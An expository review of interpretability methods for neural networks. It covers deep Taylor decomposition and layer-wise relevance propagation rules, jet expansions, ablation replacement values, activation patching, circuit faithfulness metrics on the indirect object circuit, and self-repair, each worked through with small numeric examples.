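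Averaging over many expansion points avoids having to justify a single one. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) add random noise to the input to create 100 to 200 expansion points, then average the credits. On 1,000 photographs, the resulting maps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients and better at finding pixels whose removal lowered the network's score. The width of the noise becomes the free parameter, and Goh and colleagues tune it for each image to improve one of those two measures. In the loan model, which is linear, points scattered evenly around an applicant give credits that cancel. The exact average is therefore zero for both income and credit history, and any credit left in a finite sample is sampling error.

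### How root points become propagation rules

Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which replaces the one hard expansion of the whole network with many easy ones. It works on networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The analyst first gives the output neuron a credit, called relevance, equal to its value. The analyst then treats that relevance as a function of the neurons one layer down, expands the function at a root point, and passes the resulting credits to those neurons. Each neuron adds up the credits it receives from above, and the analyst repeats the expansion until the credits reach the pixels.

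An active ReLU neuron is linear all the way down to where its output reaches zero, so a single neuron leaves no remainder, and its credits add up to its output. But a neuron with two inputs has a whole line of root points. Montavon and colleagues pick one by choosing a direction v and moving from the input along it until the output is zero. If the neuron has weights w and relevance R, input i then gets

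Rᵢ = vᵢwᵢ / (Σₖ vₖwₖ) × R

Formulas of this kind are called propagation rules. Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses such rules to pass credit backward through a network, and chose the rules largely by trial and error. Deep Taylor decomposition was a later attempt to derive them.

A neuron with weights (2, −1), no bias and input (2, 1) outputs 4 − 1 = 3. Its root points, where the output is zero, are all the points where x₂ = 2x₁. The z⁺ rule finds a root by changing only the inputs with positive weights, while the w² rule uses the root nearest the input. Gradient×input multiplies each input's gradient by its value, which amounts to putting the root at zero.

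| Rule | Root point | Change from root to input | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| w² | (0.8, 1.6) | (1.2, −0.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gradient×input | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 |

The credits sum to 3 each time, but the credit for x₂ is zero, positive or negative depending on the expansion point. As with baselines, each attribution is correct for its own comparison. x₂ has the same value at (0.5, 1) as at the input, so it gets no credit. It falls from 1.6 at the w² root to 1 at the input, which raises the output because its weight is negative. When the expansion point is zero, x₂ rises from 0 to 1, which lowers the output.

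Montavon and colleagues choose between rules based on which input values are possible. They use w² when inputs can be any number, and z⁺ for neurons that receive only non-negative values from other ReLU neurons. The range of possible inputs doesn't determine the root even in the example, where the nearest root, (0.8, 1.6), is non-negative but z⁺ uses a more distant one. They use z⁺ for convenience, because the nearest root can fall outside the allowed range for other neurons, while z⁺ always gives a permitted root with a simple formula.

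The constraint excludes very little. Expanding at (50.5, 101), a valid non-negative root, gives credits of −97 and 100. Montavon and colleagues also want every credit to be non-negative, which would rule that out. But they point out that a method could satisfy all their formal conditions by spreading the output evenly over the pixels of every image, or by assigning all of it to the first pixel.

For the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, they use another rule, zᴮ, which depends on the lowest and highest values a pixel may take. In the example, zᴮ gives credits of 2 and 1 if the inputs may range from 0 to 3, but 1.5 each if they may range from 0 to 5, even though the neuron and the input values are the same.

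### The adjustable rules of relevance propagation

LRP as people use it has further settings. The αβ rule hands out α times the neuron's output among the inputs that pushed it up and subtracts β times the output from those that pushed it down, with α − β = 1. The γ rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the credit. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by something close to zero. The same neuron gives:

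| Setting | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (the same as z⁺) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| γ = 0 (the same as gradient×input) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| γ = 1 | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| ε = 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls α, β, γ and ε free "interpretability-hyperparameters". Deep Taylor decomposition covers only some of their values. For example, the credits for α = 2 would need a root at (−1, −2), which no ReLU layer can produce. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on LRP, accordingly says that LRP corresponds to deep Taylor decomposition "in some cases", and recommends the αβ rule because it works well in practice.

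Users have often judged parameter settings by how good the heat maps look. Montavon and colleagues write that users typically choose LRP's α and ε to give heat maps "the desired quality", and their comparison shows that the choice doesn't carry over. Setting α to 2 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, but it gave maps that were too sparse on GoogleNet, another image classifier, and produced a lot of negative relevance on handwritten digits. They present deep Taylor decomposition as more stable and free of tuning, but concede that LRP's maps were sharper and assigned less relevance to unimportant parts of the image.

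### Explanations that ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that send credit backward through a network by modified rules, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. They found that the explanations from every method except DeepLIFT did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Those layers determine which class the network predicts, so an explanation that doesn't depend on their parameters can't explain the prediction.

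Sixt and colleagues explain that the z⁺ rule has this problem because it never produces a negative number. Each layer mixes the credits from above in non-negative shares, and repeated mixing removes the effect of where the credit started. Suppose every layer has two neurons and passes 60% of each neuron's credit to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the credit on the left neuron, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the right. After one layer the splits are 60:40 and 40:60. After three they are 50.4:49.6 and 49.6:50.4, and the two heat maps look the same.

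The z⁺ rule can also credit an input that has no effect on the output, as Sarpong and Commey note for some LRP rules. For example, a network with non-negative inputs x₁ and x₂ can have one hidden neuron that computes x₁ + x₂, another that computes x₂, and an output that subtracts the second from the first. The output is always x₁. At (1, 1), the z⁺ rule gives all the credit to the first neuron, because the second has a negative weight to the output, and then splits that credit evenly between x₁ and x₂. Gradient×input gives x₂ no credit, and neither does the z⁺ rule if the network instead passes x₁ directly to the output. The z⁺ rule's credits therefore depend on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes.

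Defenders of LRP have replied that nobody should use one rule for every layer. Some of the method's developers had published a similar observation at about the same time, from a photograph of a tiger cat next to a Bernese mountain dog. When they applied a single rule throughout VGG-16, an image classifier, the maps for the two animals were nearly indistinguishable or too noisy to use. Maps that used different rules for different layers separated the animals. The usual recipe is gradient×input or the ε rule near the output, where negative credits keep the classes distinct, and z⁺ or γ nearer the input, where gradients fluctuate strongly. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations track the model's behavior better than any single rule.

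This improves the method but repairs only part of the fault. In a 2022 follow-up, Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf pointed out that z⁺ still fixes the pattern within the layers where it applies. If the last of those layers has an 8 × 8 grid, the layers above it can brighten or dim each of the 64 patches but can't change what a patch shows. Choosing rules by layer also multiplies the number of defensible settings. In 2019, Grégoire Montavon and several co-developers advised users to inspect their network's layers and ask the person receiving the explanation which kind is easiest to understand. That is sensible advice about communication, but it leaves the choice of rule a matter of taste.

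Leila Arras and colleagues offered a different defense of the z⁺ rule in 2022. They used networks that answer questions about artificial scenes of cubes, spheres and other solids, where the relevant objects are known, and found that the rule highlighted those objects particularly well. They suggested that the loss of information might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type to 93% accuracy and compared 1,000 of its heat maps. The map changed when they asked a different question, but when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer to the same question, it looked just like the map for the right answer. A heat map that highlights the right object is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because in this design the question enters the network below the final layers, and the z⁺ rule can pick out what the question is about without showing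 why one answer beat another.

### What the Taylor theory allows

Sixt and Landgraf also challenged the theory meant to justify the rules. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which the same neurons are active and the slopes are constant. A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the expansion point lies in the same region as the input. They proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region from which an analyst may choose root points.

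Within that region, if the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the layered procedure reduces to the network's gradient at the input times the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, that is gradient×input. This is awkward because Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition to get something more stable than the gradient.

If the root points instead move with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. For the single neuron with input (2, 1), the z⁺ rule gives the root (0.5, 1) and the credits (3, 0). To continue to the next layer down, the analyst needs to know how the 3 would change if the input changed, which depends on how the root would move. The theory lets the root stay where it is or slide along the line of roots at any speed. The credits at this neuron are (3, 0) in every case, but the slopes that go into the next expansion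 can be anything.

Sixt and Landgraf then tested whether root points stay in the right region. They built a randomly weighted network with three layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs under four rules: gradient×input, γ = 1, w² and z⁺. The theory requires every root point to have the same gradient as its input, but none of the four rules achieved this. Under γ = 1, only 38.70% of root points had the same gradient, and 13.85% gave exactly the same output as the input, which should never happen, because a root point is meant to remove what the network detected. A tiny, untrained network is enough to refute a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how large the errors are in a working classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of regions grows quickly with depth.

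The rules may still give good explanations, but tests have to show it. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) provides a test with a known answer. The study planted signals in artificial biological networks, trained models that classified most of them perfectly, and measured how much relevance landed on the planted nodes. The ε and γ rules put about 93 to 98% of it there and always ranked a true node first. The αβ and z⁺ rules put about 55 to 67% there and ranked a true node first only 60 to 64% of the time. All four did poorly on a needle-in-a-haystack task, where the models themselves reached only about 80% accuracy. The rules were applied to the same models, so the differences in results come entirely from the rules. At these rates, someone using αβ or z⁺ to look for disease genes would get a wrong top candidate in more than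 a third of cases. The study used ε from then on, and these results are a good reason to do so on graphs of this kind. They don't show that z⁺ is worse in general, since it did so well at finding cubes and spheres.

The same problem arises in transformers. Attention passes information between tokens by multiplying an attention weight, which sets how much to take from another token, by a value, which is the information taken. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. Expanding at (0.5, 0) gives all the credit to the value, and expanding at (0, 4) gives it all to the weight. CP-LRP, a variant of LRP for transformers, treats attention weights as constants, so only values receive credit. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, argues that this ignores how the model computed those weights, and uses a Taylor decomposition to split the credit equally between weight and value.

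The choice could easily change a finding. In the indirect object example, where "Mary" is the right continuation, the second "John" matters partly because it shifts attention away from John and toward Mary. A rule that assigns credit only through values misses that contribution. Researchers were still comparing the two rules in 2025 as ways to estimate, with little compute, how removing a token would change the output.

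### Jet expansions

All the methods so far assign credit to inputs or neurons. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, use Taylor expansions to divide a language model's output among the paths that information can take through its layers. In the residual stream the contributions of different layers simply add up, but the next layer applies a nonlinear function f to the sum, and after that there is no obvious way to say which part of the result came from which contribution. Chen and colleagues expand f around each contribution separately and take a weighted average:

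f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (expansion of f at cᵢ, evaluated at y) + remainder

Here y is the sum, each contribution cᵢ is an expansion point, or center, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The order of the expansion is another setting. Order 0 uses only the value of f at the center, order 1 adds the slopes, and order 2 adds the curvature. An order-0 expansion with the current residual stream as its only center is the logit lens, a standard tool for reading a prediction out of a middle layer.

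Suppose f(y) = y². Path A contributes 1 and path B contributes 2, so y = 3 and the output is 9. At y = 3, the first-order expansion around 1 gives 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5, and the expansion around 2 gives 4 + 4 × (3 − 2) = 8. Each path's credit is its expansion value times its weight.

| Weights (A, B) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
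| 0, 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Path B is more important when the weights are equal, but path A is more important when they are 0.8 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the weights that minimize the remainder. In this example, that choice gives B everything and A nothing, even though A supplied a third of the sum.

Using a higher order makes the problem worse here. The second-order expansion of y² is exact from any center, so both expansions equal 9 and the remainder is 0 for every choice of weights. Minimizing the remainder can therefore no longer determine the weights, and each path's credit is 9 times the weight the analyst gave it. Neither a zero remainder nor completeness proves that the credit is divided correctly.

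For other functions, raising the order may never make the remainder vanish, because the centers stay fixed. For example, expanding the natural logarithm at 1 and evaluating the expansion at 3 gives 2, 0, 2.67 and −1.33 at orders one to four, while the true value is 1.10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe jet expansions as ways of rewriting a model rather than approximating it, and say that users should treat the order and the weights as hyperparameters.

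Chen and colleagues' evidence that the rewriting is useful comes mostly from experiments on language models. Over 100 sentences, the scores from the expansions pointed in nearly the same direction as the models' own scores, with cosine similarities close to 1 in many settings, though the pattern varied between model families. This agreement supports the total but, as the y² example shows, can't support the split. Interventions are a better check on the split. From the expansion, Chen and colleagues inferred that one block of Llama-2-7B adds endings such as "-ing", and when they disabled the block, the logit for that ending fell by 9.69. When they disabled a part of OLMo-7B that they had linked to phrases such as "into account", the drop was only 0.0001, which is very weak evidence for that link.

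Chen and colleagues also used the method to test whether safety training removes toxic knowledge or hides it. On a standard benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 21.25 for toxicity and its safety-trained chat version scored 0. The total probability that the expansion assigned to toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, and they concluded that the chat model had kept the knowledge. But the word pairs come only from paths that bypass attention, so the measure would not have detected safety training that worked by changing attention. A test that needs no expansion supports the conclusion better. After strongly suggestive prompts, the chat model produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

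## Choosing what replaces an ablated component

Chen and colleagues checked their jet expansions by disabling parts of a language model and measuring how far its scores fell. For each ablation, the analyst has to choose a replacement value, much as they would choose a baseline when analyzing inputs.

In the table of common replacements below, a(x) is the component's normal activation on the input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same dataset.

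| Ablation | Replacement value | What it deletes | What the new value still carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component supplied | Nothing |
| Mean | E[a(X′)] | Whatever varies between inputs | Whatever is the same for every input |
| Resample | a(X′) | Whatever is specific to x | Whatever is the same for every input, plus details of X′ |
| Counterfactual | a(x_c), where x_c is an edited copy of x | Whatever the edit changed | Everything else about x |
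| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | Part of everything, and more as σ grows | A blurred copy of a(x) |
| Optimal | The constant a* that disturbs the output least | Whatever is specific to x | Whatever constant helps the model most |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the optimal version. Its constant is

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

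where M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the activation set to a, and L measures the difference between the two.

The replacements also differ in how far they take the model from its normal activations. Zero may be far from anything the component produces. The mean lies in the middle of the component's normal values, but the component may never produce it. A resampled activation is one the component produced on another input, so it can clash with the activations of other components, which still reflect the current input. Gaussian noise pushes activations in random directions that the model didn't encounter in training. An optimal constant may not resemble a normal activation, because the analyst chooses it only for its effect on the output.

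### A component that outputs 4 or 6

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next unit answers correctly whenever that output exceeds 3. The intact model is always right, but zero ablation makes it always wrong, so the component looks essential. Mean ablation replaces the output with 5, and resampling replaces it with 4 or 6. Both leave the model always right, so the component looks irrelevant. Both results are accurate because the next unit needs the component's output to be above 3 but doesn't use the difference between 4 and 6.

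Which ablations give the same result depends on what the next unit does. The table gives the model's accuracy after each ablation. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| What the next unit does | Zero | Mean | Resample | Noise | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly if the output exceeds 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Has to tell 4 from 6, using a cutoff of 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 84% | 50% |
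| Takes the answer from an identical second component, but fails if the two differ by 2 or more | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% | 100% |

When the task is to tell 4 from 6, every ablation that removes all information about the input reduces the model to chance accuracy. Noise does less damage only because much of the signal survives it. When the model has an identical second component, the ablated one is redundant, yet resampling it still halves accuracy because the new value contradicts the other component half the time. Li and Janson call the loss of useful information "deletion" and the damage from false or contradictory information "spoofing", and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

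### The indirect object circuit

Much of the evidence from real models concerns indirect object identification, the task of ending "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that does this in GPT-2 small. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

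Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token position separately. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads in seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before.
- Previous token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition by another route.
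- S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Backup name mover heads start copying the name when someone ablates the regular name movers.

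To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it. Zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones, so the researchers replaced each head's output with its mean instead. They computed the means over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A name always repeats in the original sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved that information and helped the model with the task. They also averaged within each sentence template, which preserved the grammar.

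### How the faithfulness score moved

With these settings the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference:

faithfulness = (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong) × 100%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. They define an ablation by six choices. M is the logits of the full model, and F is the logits when only the circuit works normally.

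| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those outside the circuit | Those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one | Damage a normal run |
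| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Ablating a node changes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes that output for only one of them. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two made all the same choices.

The score for the indirect object circuit changed with nearly every choice tested. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, including those where the circuit is supposed to work, lowered the score. Averaging over more three-name sentences raised it steadily, and it was also higher with the names in one order than in the other.

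Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates the other edges and takes those positions into account. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, not that the result is better. The ablated parts must normally hold the preference back. At 87%, the circuit seems to lack parts that strengthen the preference. Changing the ablation therefore reverses the conclusion about what the circuit leaves out.

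The result also depends on whether researchers average over sentences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 and 3. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 / 3, or 83%. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (200% + 60%) / 2, or 130%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher percentages on the real data. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences.

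Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model, and it scored much better under edge ablation with means than with resampling. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated that whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When they resampled instead, it was never right, because the new activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. This is an example of spoofing in a real model, since resampling pushed the model toward a particular wrong answer.

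### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Those experiments show that a circuit's score depends on the ablation, but not whether the circuit itself does. Miller and colleagues tested this on X-Proportion, a tiny transformer compiled from a written program instead of trained. For each position in a string, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For "yxzxw" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. Because the program is known, there should be no dispute about the true circuit.

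Resampling and zero ablation give different results for one edge, which runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only to get each token's position in the string. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces them with identical copies, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the positions and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Like the component that outputs 4 or 6, the edge carries something the model needs but that never varies.

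The choice of replacement affected a published benchmark. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms that find circuits automatically. All three used resampling or an approximation of it, but the reference circuit came from zero ablation, so the algorithms seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and rescored all three against the circuit that resampling requires. All three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task," so the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

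### Noise and replaced words

Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces a component's activations with ones saved from another run. In one common form, the analyst runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations, then runs a corrupted version of the prompt and restores one component's clean activation. If the model predicts "Paris" again, the component seems to carry the relevant information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt the prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

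They first revisited a well-known claim that language models retrieve facts in their early-to-middle MLP blocks. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored five adjacent MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 of 48 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replaced words. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic problems in another model, however, replaced words gave the sharper peak.

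In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 sentences, using either noise or replacement, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The two methods detected different heads under every measure of effect. Under two of these measures, noise made a first-layer head appear harmful to the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signaling that a name has repeated. Replacement did not produce the wrong sign under any measure.

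Zhang and Nanda examined the model's attention heads to explain the difference. On clean sentences, the name mover heads give the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. When another name replaces the repeated one, the heads behave the same way with the names switched. With noise, they give the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full preference for the right name after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but together with the wrong sign it's a good reason to prefer replacement when a suitable word exists.

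The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that with slightly less noise than researchers first used, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption.

An analyst who replaces words still has to choose how to edit the sentence. Swapping the roles of John and Mary shows which components track who the indirect object is. Moving the names around without changing their roles shows which components depend on the names' positions. Changing all the names at once affects everything related to them. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted only the repeated mention, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first mentions of both names. Each edit tests for something different, so a head that one edit misses may still be important.

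### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that the optimal constant is the best replacement if the analyst wants to know how well the model could have done without a component's information about the input. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values all remove that information completely. If one gives a higher loss than another, the extra loss can't come from the lost information, so Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. They prove that no replacement independent of the input can do better than the optimal constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

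Researchers ablated one attention head or MLP block of GPT-2 small at a time and measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions on indirect object sentences from the original ones. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation with random new names, which causes fewer contradictions because it keeps the rest of the sentence intact.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal loss as a share of this ablation's loss (median component) |
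|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, optimal ablation therefore avoids about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. These low losses follow from the definition of optimal ablation, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The match between its ranking of components and the counterfactual ranking is independent evidence, because nothing in the method forces the two to agree. The rankings also suggest that zero ablation gives a noticeably different order of importance as well as larger losses.

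The choice of ablation also changes how good Wang and colleagues' circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for circuits that would stay closer to the full model's predictions. With optimal ablation, the best circuit with the same number of edges had a loss only 29% lower, so the hand-built circuit looks close to the best possible for its size. With the other ablations, the hand-built circuit looks poor, because circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count the more favorable result as evidence for their method, because careful manual work probably found the important parts. That is reasonable, but it chooses the test by assuming the circuit is right, so the test can't then independently confirm the circuit.

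One test of factual recall used an optimal constant instead of noise to hide the subject of each prompt from GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant concentrates the effect in fewer layers, but that alone doesn't show that the location is correct.

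Optimal ablation has free parameters of its own. No formula gives the constant, so the analyst has to train it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, starts from the mean, trains for up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if the loss on separate data stops improving. The proof's guarantee applies only to the exact constant, not to an imperfectly trained one. The constant also depends on the training target. Li and Janson train it to keep the ablated model's predictions close to the original model's, including its mistakes, while *MIB* minimizes the usual language-modeling loss on the task data. When an analyst trains hundreds of constants at once to test a circuit, the constants may supply part of the task's solution, and the circuit's score then overstates what the circuit does.

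### Compensation by later layers

Even a well-chosen replacement can understate what a component does, because other parts of the model respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) compared each layer's direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and the total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also harm later layers.

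When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit appears to add only 0.3 when someone ablates it. Both numbers are correct, but 1.0 measures the layer's direct contribution, while 0.3 measures the loss that remains after later layers compensate.

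Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads across several families of models, on ordinary text. It was partial on average and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the effect is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing logits, a transformer divides its residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. Ablation usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If a head in the last layer directly adds d to the right answer's logit, and its replacement adds nothing, the logit changes by

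(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.31 when S/S′ is 1.02. When S/S′ is 1.06, ablating it raises the logit by 0.07, so the head appears to have been lowering the logit even though its contribution was positive.

The replacement value affects this ratio. On the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. They roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for only about 30% of the compensation, so neither remedy removes all of it.

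The direction of patching also affects whether an analyst notices backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. An analyst who only breaks components can therefore miss heads that back each other up, and one who only restores them can miss heads that depend on each other.

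Compensation is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs in it, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head that loses 70% of its apparent effect may still stand out. But heads near the cutoff could be included or left out, and on narrow tasks compensation may hide a head's effect completely.

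### Gradient approximations of patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which is slow when there are thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If the clean input is x, the corrupted one is x′ and the score is L, the estimate for a component is

(a(x′) − a(x)) × ∂L(x)/∂a

Attribution patching is a first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation, so, like the gradient, it can miss large effects where the response has leveled off. Suppose the next unit's score is 1/(1 + e^(−4(a−3))), where a is the component's output. The score rises from 0 to 1 around a = 3. If the corrupted input lowers a from 6 to 0, patching lowers the score from almost 1 to almost 0, but attribution patching estimates a change of only −0.0001 because the slope at a = 6 is nearly zero.

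Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead uses the average slope between the two inputs. If the component's output falls evenly between them, averaging over the usual five points gives an estimate of −0.74, much closer to the true change of −1. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a single gradient but computes it with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. The analyst therefore has to choose where to take the gradient and which rules to compute it with, as well as the replacement value.

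In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They kept the 10% of components with the highest scores on each example, and built each task's circuit from those that recurred in at least half the examples. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The two methods also selected different kinds of components. For indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit was 95% MLP blocks, while the RelP circuit was 81% attention heads. Two papers that each used only one of these methods could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model does this task mainly in MLP blocks or attention heads.

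### Repeating a study under mean ablation

Li and Subramani mainly asked whether circuits recur across examples of a task and whether they are specific to that task. They tested circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks, and circuits built from single neurons inside the MLP blocks. They ran their main tests with zero ablation, then repeated them using means over corrupted inputs instead of zeros.

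In the table, necessity is how much more accuracy a model loses from ablating a task's circuit than from ablating a same-sized random set of components, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task from ablating that task's circuit than from ablating another task's.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
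|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

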